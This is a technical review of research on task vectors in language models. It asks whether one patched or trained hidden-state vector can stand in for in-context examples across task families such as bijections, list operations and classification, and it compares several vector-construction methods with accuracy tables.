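| Family | No examples | One vector, no examples | One example | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.60% | 63.30% | 61.80% | 78.40% |
| Algorithmic | 14.07% | 84.73% | 72.80% | 82.73% |
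| Translation | 8.60% | 62.07% | 43.27% | 72.40% |
| Linguistic | 12.53% | 82.58% | 57.07% | 88.89% |
| Bijection | 10.31% | 42.27% | 41.91% | 57.91% |

Models score lowest on bijection tasks when given one vector, but they also score lowest on them when given examples. The vector recovers 67% of the gain from four examples on bijections and 79% on knowledge tasks. The 67% overstates how well the vector captures bijections, because a vector that handles only one direction can get close to half the queries right.

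If a vector acts like one example, the third and fourth columns should be similar. They are similar for knowledge and bijection tasks, but in the other three families the vector beats a real example by 12 to 26 points. The gap isn't surprising, because ten examples can settle details that one leaves open, and a blend of them could in principle be clearer than any single example. However, it makes the proposal harder to test, since we can assume the "representative" example is as informative as needed to fit the results, unless something like the rank limit restricts it.

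### Several vectors in a prompt with examples

If one vector acts like one example, several vectors should act like several examples. Dong and colleagues tested this by patching a different vector into every arrow of a few-shot prompt. In Pythia 12B with three examples, accuracy on bijection tasks was 55.73% without a patch, 58.76% with one vector at the last arrow, and 59.56% with a vector at each of the four arrows.

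The additional vectors added 0.8 points, less than the standard deviation of either score over five trials (1.5 and 1.3 points). The effect may still be real, because several vectors beat one on bijections in all eight comparisons (one to four examples in each of Pythia 12B and LLaMA 13B). The average gain was 0.8 points in Pythia and 1.8 in LLaMA.

This only weakly supports the theory, which implies that bijections should benefit most. In Pythia, knowledge tasks gained slightly more, 1.1 points on average. Each vector also came from its own ten-example prompt, so the four vectors drew on 40 examples and the single vector on ten. The extra data alone could explain a small improvement.

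A more direct test would replace the real examples with two meaningless pairs before the query, then patch a vector from "a → A" prompts into one pair's arrow and a vector from "A → a" prompts into the other's. If vectors act like examples, the two together should let the model switch case correctly.

### Assumptions that fail in language models

Dong and colleagues attribute the small gain to a difference between their simplified model and real language models. Every arrow in the simplified model can draw on the whole prompt, including later examples, but only the last arrow in a language model can, so the earlier arrows matter less. This fits Hendel and colleagues' finding that overwriting the last arrow is usually enough to switch the task.

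Several of the simplified model's other assumptions also fail. It keeps inputs and outputs in separate halves of each hidden state and produces its answer at an extra blank token after the last arrow. Dong and colleagues show that similar results hold without the separate halves, and that a wider model with more attention heads doesn't need the blank token. They list as a limitation that their analysis doesn't cover ordinary attention combined with stored knowledge and networks that process each token separately. This gap probably matters most, because stored knowledge is what makes one vector enough for naming capitals.

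Parts of the account resemble what happens in language models. Using a measure that combines attention weights with their effect on the loss, the researchers found that answer tokens took in information from their own pairs at layer 10, and that the last arrow took in information from all the answer tokens at layer 12. Patching worked best at layer 13. Bakalova and colleagues found the same order by cutting connections. The theory also predicts that later examples have more weight in the vector when tokens can't attend to later ones, and changing the examples one at a time showed this pattern.

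The rank limit applies to vectors formed by blending examples and used as a single example, not to everything a hidden state can carry. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (2026) describes training one vector to carry several tasks, with a number in the prompt indicating which task to perform. It concludes that a hidden state can hold much more than one task, but leaves the exact limit open.

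### Known and new tasks in small models

In the linear transformer, no task is more familiar than another. Testing whether recalling a known task differs from learning a new one requires a model that has seen some tasks far more often than others. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* reports such experiments with small transformers trained on three kinds of data: rolls of biased dice, linear regression, and sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. For the dice, each task is a set of six probabilities, one per face, and the model predicts the next roll.

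The vector for a known task is defined as the difference between its average hidden state and the average over all tasks, once the model has seen a long sequence. The first experiments used three tasks, so their vectors formed a triangle. Early in a sequence, the hidden state was near the middle of the triangle. As evidence built up, it moved towards one corner, and its position closely tracked the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the three tasks.

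A point in the triangle can't represent every possible die. A die's probabilities have five free values, because the sixth follows from the others, while a triangle has only two dimensions. The researchers prove more generally that if new tasks vary in many more dimensions than the known task vectors span, an accurate model has to use other directions in its hidden state.

In a second set of experiments, three main tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of rare tasks shared the other 10%. With few rare tasks, the models treated a new die as a mixture of dice from training, but with many, they estimated its probabilities from the rolls. Over the range tested, this shift disappeared when the amount of data per rare task stayed fixed as the number of rare tasks grew. The shift therefore seems to come from having too little data to memorise each task.

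The researchers then removed either the directions of the three main tasks or a separate set of directions that mattered for new tasks. The table shows the share of the context's benefit that was lost. A loss above 100% means predictions were worse than with no context.

| Data | Known-task directions removed: known tasks | New tasks | Other directions removed: known tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
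| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Symbol sequences | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |

The researchers used the rare tasks to search for the second set of directions, so a large effect on new tasks partly reflects how they chose those directions. Removing the directions barely affected the known tasks, which is more informative. Removing random directions reduced performance by only 2–3%.

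So these models handle known and new tasks differently, using different directions of the same hidden states. A new task doesn't necessarily need several vectors, because one copied hidden state would carry both sets of directions. The directions for new tasks contain summaries such as how often each face has come up.

Twelve pretrained language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. On familiar word tasks such as antonyms, the hidden states moved towards the matching corner. On variants that changed the input or the answer in an unnatural way, the hidden states stayed nearly at right angles to the known task vectors, except in Gemma 3 4B. These results are only observations, and a small overlap is weak evidence without an intervention, because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway.

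The definition of a task vector fails completely for data in which a balanced string of brackets is hidden among random symbols. The hidden state depended on the whole sequence of brackets so far, and never settled into a fixed part for the task plus a part for the latest symbol. A model can therefore predict well without having a task vector in this sense.

### Heads that promote the labels and heads that choose one

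Yang, Cho and Inoue looked for the same division in language models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. They scored each attention head in two ways. Let a be the head's output at the last token. Each word has an output vector u, which the model compares with its final hidden state to compute the word's probability. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of a vector that can be written as a combination of the labels' output vectors.

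- The task-recognition score is ‖Pa‖, the length of the part of the head's output that concerns the labels.
- The task-learning score is the average of a · (u_right − u_wrong) over the wrong labels, divided by ‖Pa‖. It measures how strongly the head favours the right label.

Disabling the task-recognition heads mostly stopped the models from writing labels, while disabling the task-learning heads left them writing labels but choosing the wrong one more often. To check this separation, the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts, so that "I like it" became nonsense. With no mapping left to learn, disabling the task-learning heads made almost no difference, but disabling the task-recognition heads still badly hurt performance. They then replaced labels such as "positive" with arbitrary digits. The heads that had promoted the original labels then mattered little, but the task-learning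 heads still mattered.

They also built a vector from each group of heads. In zero-shot prompts, the task-recognition vector raised accuracy to roughly the level reached with examples, while the task-learning vector was much less effective. But in the two Qwen models, which already did fairly well without examples, both vectors worked equally well.

A vector that mainly promotes the labels can produce right answers because the model can already recognize "a great film" as positive, so the vector only has to indicate which labels to use. But the task-learning vector did better when the models had to write film reviews with a given sentiment, a task with no short list of labels.

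The task-learning heads tend to be in earlier layers than the task-recognition heads, although the names suggest that a model recognises a task before learning it. The scores measure effects on the output words, so they don't describe successive stages of reasoning.

In prompts that asked for a capital and then an antonym, disabling the task-recognition heads for one part also harmed the other, while disabling the task-learning heads for one part barely affected the other. The two parts of the answer therefore share some heads, even though a vector taken from before the answer works only for the first part. Shared heads don't imply a shared vector, since the same head can carry different information at each point in the answer.

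### When small models form a usable vector

Models trained from scratch can learn a task without forming a vector that works when patched. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* describes small GPT-2 models trained on linear regression with six-dimensional inputs and new coefficients in every prompt. In a three-layer model, patching a single hidden state gave a squared error of about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random predictions. The error was somewhat lower when the model was given the examples themselves.

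Whether a usable vector formed depended on several conditions:

- **Prompt format.** It formed only when the output came directly after the input and a special token opened the prompt. With a token between input and output, like the arrow in ordinary prompts, the researchers found no sign of one.
- **Depth.** It was clearest in models with three to five layers. In eight-layer models, patching was almost no better than guessing.
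- **Number of examples.** It was clearest just before further examples stopped improving the model's answers, and it often became weaker after that.

The vector was at the answer tokens. Each answer token drew on the previous one and updated the estimate, so its state can hold the task estimate from all the examples so far, not just one example's contribution. The failure with arrow-like tokens also fits Dong and colleagues' finding that vectors at the arrows don't reduce the error in ordinary training.

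The researchers then added a second training goal that rewarded the model for answering correctly from a patched vector alone. In eight-layer models, the vector then worked about as well as the examples if it was in a middle or late layer, and accuracy with examples stayed about the same. The deeper models had always been able to use a single vector, but ordinary training did not reward forming one.

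### Capitals and length rules under each theory

None of these studies set out to predict the contrast between knowledge tasks and rule-induction tasks, which Zheng and colleagues had already described in 2024. Dong and colleagues did make a new prediction, that one vector would fail on most bijections, and the results largely agree. But their rank limit does not imply that one vector should fail on sorting.

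The rule for 2-D points shows why. Suppose the answer is +1 when the second coordinate is larger and −1 when the first is, and the examples are (0, 1) → +1 and (1, 0) → −1. If the examples are kept separate, they give the estimate (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). Applying this estimate to a query subtracts the first coordinate from the second, and the sign of the result matches the answer. All the answers lie on one line, from −1 to +1, so the matrix has rank one. If anything, the limit should make sorting into two labels easier for a single vector than naming capitals.

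Blending the examples with the wrong weights could still cause a failure. One vector gives the right rule when the weights are 1 and −1, but with equal weights the outputs cancel and the answer to every query is 0. In the first layer of the simplified model, the weights depend on an example's position, not its label, so the model could easily lose the rule when a prompt's labels are in random order. This would explain a poor score on sorting, but only after the fact, and Dong and colleagues didn't test such tasks.

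The experiments with small models only partly support the contrast between recalling a task and learning one. They confirm that the two can use different parts of a hidden state. But the three-layer regression model held much of a newly learned rule in one vector, which should not happen if new rules always need several vectors. Depth, prompt format and the training objective all affected whether the vector formed, and none of these is a property of the task family.

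The work on attention heads comes closest to explaining the difference. Promoting the right kind of answer is nearly enough when the model has already learned which capital belongs to which country. It isn't enough for the length rule, and Qwen2.5 7B's single vector also held something about length. Researchers could look for this information by building one vector from the task-recognition heads and another from the task-learning heads on a length task, then patching each into prompts with random labels. The task-recognition vector should score no better than chance. If the task-learning vector did no better, the rule would have to reach the answer by some other path.

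## Can a better-made single vector do the work of several?

A single vector may fail because no single vector can carry the task or because researchers extracted a poor one. Most failures so far involve vectors that researchers copied or averaged from a model while it read examples. How the vector is made matters even on easy tasks. On the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, single-prompt vectors did much better than function vectors. When Ding and colleagues instead trained two vectors on the right answers, average accuracy on those tasks was 91.5%, compared with 75.8% for the single-prompt vector and 90.8% for the models with 15 examples.

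One could therefore argue that the evidence for several vectors only shows that the single vector was poorly extracted. Several groups have since built better vectors, but often by giving up part of what made the original a single vector. Three of the methods have similar names (Learnable, Learned and Linear Task Vector) and share the abbreviation LTV.

### Weighting every attention head

A function vector in GPT-J gives ten attention heads a weight of 1 and the other 438 a weight of 0. Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, let gradient descent choose the weights:

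1. Take each head's average output ā(ℓ, j), as for a function vector.
2. Give every head a weight ω(ℓ, j), and sum the weighted averages within each layer: v(ℓ) = Σⱼ ω(ℓ, j) ā(ℓ, j).
3. Add each v(ℓ) to the hidden state at its own layer, in a prompt with shuffled answers.
4. Adjust the weights to make the right answer more likely, leaving the model itself unchanged. Repeat.

In GPT-J, the result is a set of 28 vectors, one for each layer, although the abstract calls it a single task vector. The set is the same for every query.

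On 15 language tasks with one-token answers, this method beat four others in 29 of 30 comparisons. With no examples in the prompt, its accuracy averaged 41%, compared with 24% for function vectors and 26% for Hendel and colleagues' method. An older method that also inserts one vector per layer averaged 31%, so part of the improvement may come from inserting a vector at every layer.

Many of the scores are still low. For sentiment, the vectors alone give 11% and shuffled examples alone give 75%, but together they give 94.5%. The vectors seem to carry the relation between a text and its label, but not which labels to write.

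Saglam and colleagues also tested small GPT-2 models on numerical functions, such as linear functions with new coefficients in each prompt. Only the examples define such a function, so the task comes close to rule induction. The models normally fail when a prompt contains more examples than the training prompts did. With the learned vectors, the error on these longer prompts was about as low as on prompts of the usual length.

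However, the examples were still in the prompt, so the vectors may have helped the model handle long prompts while the coefficients came from the examples. Saglam and colleagues argue that the vectors encode the task, because fine-tuning with about 196,000 trainable numbers did not produce the same improvement. To test whether the vectors hold the coefficients, the researchers would have to remove the examples.

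### Training the vector itself

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, do without examples altogether. (Three of the four researchers also wrote the study of task-recognition heads.) They add a vector θ to the last token's hidden state at one layer and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is a query without examples and y is the right answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, θ has 4,096 numbers, which are the same for every query. Of all these methods, this one tests most directly whether a single fixed vector can be enough.

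The tasks were naming capital cities, giving antonyms, giving a word's first letter in upper case, and four kinds of text classification. At layer 16, the trained vector scored 83.5%, the single-prompt vector 37.8% and the function vector 37.3%. With eight examples in the prompt, the model scored just under 80%. The trained vector also did best at every other layer, including late layers where extracted vectors largely stop working.

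Adding a trained vector at every fourth layer raised accuracy only to 86.4%. The extra vectors added little further improvement, as when Dong and colleagues patched a vector into every arrow.

Trained vectors partly encode which labels to write. When Yang and colleagues converted late-layer vectors directly into words, they got words related to the task. The vectors for two tasks that share the labels "true" and "false" also pointed in fairly similar directions. Early-layer vectors gave unrelated words, because later layers still had to turn them towards the labels.

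One vector can also influence a longer answer. Yang and colleagues trained a vector to elicit short-sighted answers to questions that offered a choice between a quick reward and a larger, later one. A language model rated these answers as better illustrations of short-sightedness than answers produced with examples in the prompt. But this task requires the same attitude throughout an answer, whereas a car record requires a colour, then a city, then a model.

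### Computing a new vector for each query

The Linear Task Vector, from *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, aims to reproduce the probabilities a model gives when it has examples. No formula gives the best match directly, so the method matches hidden states instead. Let h₀(x) be the final-layer state for query x without examples, and h₁(x) the state with 30 examples. The method finds the matrix W that minimises

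Σ ‖h₁(x) − h₀(x) − W h₀(x)‖² + λ‖W‖²

over 256 queries, without using their answers. The last term keeps the numbers in W small. For a new query, the experimenter adds W h₀(x) to the final-layer state, so each query gets its own vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, W contains about 16.8 million numbers.

Across the five models, the method's lead over its best rival averages 5.7 percentage points and ranges from 2.9 to 9.2. The abstract reports an average improvement of 9.2% across eight classification datasets and five models, but that figure is the lead in LLaMA-2 13B alone, where the method scored 79.5% against 70.2%.

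One comparison seems to count heavily against a fixed vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing W h₀(x) with the same vector c for every query lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 55.7%, below the 63.5% the model gets with no vector. But this failure comes from inserting c at the final layer. If U is the matrix that turns the final state into word scores, then

U(h + c) = Uh + Uc

The vector changes each word's score by the same amount for every query, so it can't make "positive" more likely for good film reviews and "negative" more likely for bad ones.

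No layers follow a final-layer patch, so W has to apply the task to the query. A single-prompt vector inserted at an earlier layer of the same model scored 70.8%, which is a fairer measure of what a fixed vector can do.

The researchers also tested linear functions of six inputs, with new coefficients each time. Llama 3.1 8B had a mean squared error of 3.97 with 30 examples and 5.13 with the Linear Task Vector. Always answering zero would give an error of about 6, because the inputs and coefficients come from standard normal distributions. The vector therefore provides about 43% of the error reduction that the examples provide. In a second, nonlinear task, the model's error with examples was 3.33, worse than the error of about 3 from always answering zero, so the model had not learned a rule that a vector could recover.

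For longer answers, the best version recovered 29% of the gain from examples on translation, 24% on summaries and 23% on maths word problems. For maths, this required adding a new vector before every token of the answer. Adding a vector only before the first token left accuracy slightly lower than with no examples.

### Recording what each head takes from the examples

The operators of Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, go furthest from a single vector. (This is a different group from the one that mixed several tasks in a prompt.) They start from the fact that a head's weighted mixture can be split into a part from the examples and a part from everything else:

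u = w u′ + b

Here u′ is the output the head would have if the examples were hidden, w is the share of its attention that goes to the other tokens, and b is what it brings from the examples. If a head gives 60% of its attention to the examples, w is 0.4.

The equation holds for every head and every prompt, whether or not the model forms a task vector. It was unclear whether w and b vary little enough between queries for a new query to reuse them. Xiong and colleagues averaged both over 32 prompts with the same eight examples and different queries. They then gave the model a prompt without examples and applied the averages to every head in every layer, at the formatting tokens, the query tokens and the answer tokens as the model wrote them.

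The averages are fixed, but their effect varies because w multiplies u′, which the model recomputes for each query. In Llama 3.1 8B, b alone contains 131,072 numbers for each kind of position.

They tested four models on eight tasks, including three that use lists of 5 to 12 letters. These are the accuracies on the list tasks in the two 8-billion-parameter models:

| Model and task | Examples | Single-prompt vector | Function vector | Task operator |
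|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, uppercase | 100% | 88% | 51% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reverse | 48% | 6% | 6% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, remove duplicates | 38% | 2% | 2% | 28% |
| Qwen3 8B, uppercase | 100% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B, reverse | 67% | 9% | 21% | 60% |
| Qwen3 8B, remove duplicates | 77% | 9% | 57% | 66% |

A single vector does well on uppercasing even though the answer can be twelve letters long. The model can convert each letter separately, whereas to reverse a list or remove duplicates it has to keep track of the other letters. Still, one extracted vector is sometimes enough even for removing duplicates, as the function vector scored 57% on that task in Qwen3 8B.

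Removing the operators from the query's own tokens lowered accuracy on reversal in Qwen3 4B from 39% to 9%, but left uppercasing at 100%. Reversal seems to depend on the examples affecting how the model reads the list. A patch at the last separator comes too late to change that reading, which could also explain the counting failures.

The operators also helped with reasoning. On maths word problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 38% without examples, 80% with them and 76% with the operators. But the scoring looked for the phrase "The answer is", which appears in the examples, so part of that gain may come from learning how to present the answer.

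Xiong and colleagues conclude that a vector fixed in advance can't capture tasks whose answers depend closely on the details of the input. In one test that seems to support this, they dropped the scaling, recalculated each added vector as the average difference the examples make to a head's output, and applied these vectors at the formatting tokens. Qwen3 4B then scored 0% on five tasks, including translation. But a single-prompt vector scores 44% on the same translation task, so the result doesn't show that fixed vectors can't translate. Adding an average change to every head, whatever the query, may just disrupt the model.

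Their comparisons also leave out a fixed vector trained on the right answers. Such a vector might also fail to reverse a list, but the low scores of extracted vectors don't establish that it would.

### One vector for context and one for readout

Ding and colleagues train two vectors for use at different positions in the prompt. They designed the method mainly for models that read images as well as text, and tested it on six of these and five language models. They apply a readout vector to the last token and to the words that introduce the answer, such as "Answer:", and a context vector to other parts of the query, including the image and the question. Both vectors enter before the first layer, so they can affect the whole model, and both stay the same for every query. They are trained on the correct answers, using prompts with and without examples.

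Ding and colleagues tested the vectors separately by adding each to Idefics2 for questions about photographs. With neither vector, the model often already ranked the right first word highest among the task's possible answers, but almost never wrote it. Adding only the readout vector made the model answer. Adding only the context vector made the right word rank first more often, but rarely changed what the model wrote. Accuracy was highest with both vectors.

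The readout vector changes the final token's state in much the same way for every prompt. The context vector's effect becomes specific to each prompt from the middle layers onward, as the model processes the vector together with the image and question. This division of roles resembles the one between attention heads that promote a set of labels and heads that choose one of them. It differs from having one vector per example or per subtask, because every answer uses both vectors.

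On the 18 text tasks, the two vectors outperformed one vector shared by the same tokens. The advantage was about 44 points where the changes the two groups of tokens needed differed most, and 28 points where they differed least. On the image tasks, using three or seven vectors gave no further improvement.

This result doesn't rule out a single vector being enough, because the shared vector had to be the same at the image, the question and the answer cue. A vector used only at the last token avoids that compromise. Yang and colleagues trained such a vector at a middle layer, and it worked well. Ding and colleagues also conclude that their vectors mainly draw out answers the model already holds. That suits tasks about capitals and photographs, but a model has no stored answer for an arbitrary cut-off at six characters.

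### A vector that is enough and a vector the model uses

The five methods differ in how much they preserve of the original idea:

| Method | One vector? | Depends on the query? | Layers changed directly | Rules that only examples define | Multi-part answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted heads (Saglam and colleagues) | One per layer | No | All | Numerical functions, with the examples present | No |
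| Trained vector (Yang and colleagues) | Yes | No | One | No | No |
| Linear Task Vector | One per query | Yes | The last | Numerical functions | Longer text, without separate subtasks |
| Task operators (Xiong and colleagues) | A scale and a vector per head | Yes | All | No | Lists and worked solutions |
| Context and readout (Ding and colleagues) | Two | No | Input only | No | Image captions, without separate subtasks |

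None of the studies tests the length rule, the car record or an answer that mixes unrelated tasks, so the reply about poor extraction is untested on the tasks that prompted it.

Even if a single trained vector succeeds, the model may not use that vector when it learns from examples. A vector is sufficient for a task if inserting it makes the model perform the task. The model uses the vector only if it forms it while reading the examples and its answer then depends on it. Training can establish sufficiency without establishing use, because gradient descent adjusts the vector to produce the correct answers, whether or not the model would form that vector itself.

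Yang and colleagues trained a vector for the fourth token of the prompt instead of the last, and it scored 78.4%. Vectors extracted by two methods scored 2.2% and 2.7% at the same position. A vector that works at that token therefore exists, but neither method found one there in the model's own processing of examples. The extracted vectors may also have spoiled the question by changing a word in it, though the trained vector changed the same token and still worked.

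Yang and colleagues find that trained vectors move the model's hidden states towards those it has when it reads examples. They measured how well each state gave the right label, how strongly it favoured that label over the wrong ones, and how close it was to the labels in general. But any vector that makes the model answer correctly should improve these measures, even if it works differently from examples. Saglam and colleagues' vectors are closer to the model's own processing, because they combine head outputs from prompts that contain examples. Still, the weights used to combine these outputs come from training on right answers, so the model may not combine them that way itself.

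A necessity test would help connect the two. Researchers could give the model examples, remove the part of the last separator's state that points along the trained vector, and see whether accuracy falls. Removing equally large parts in random directions would show how much of the fall comes from disruption alone.

If researchers trained a vector at every layer on thousands of labelled strings and none made the model apply the length rule, that would be much stronger evidence against a single vector than a low score from an extracted one. If one did work, it would show that a single vector can hold the rule, but the model might still rely on the separate states at the answer tokens when it reads examples.
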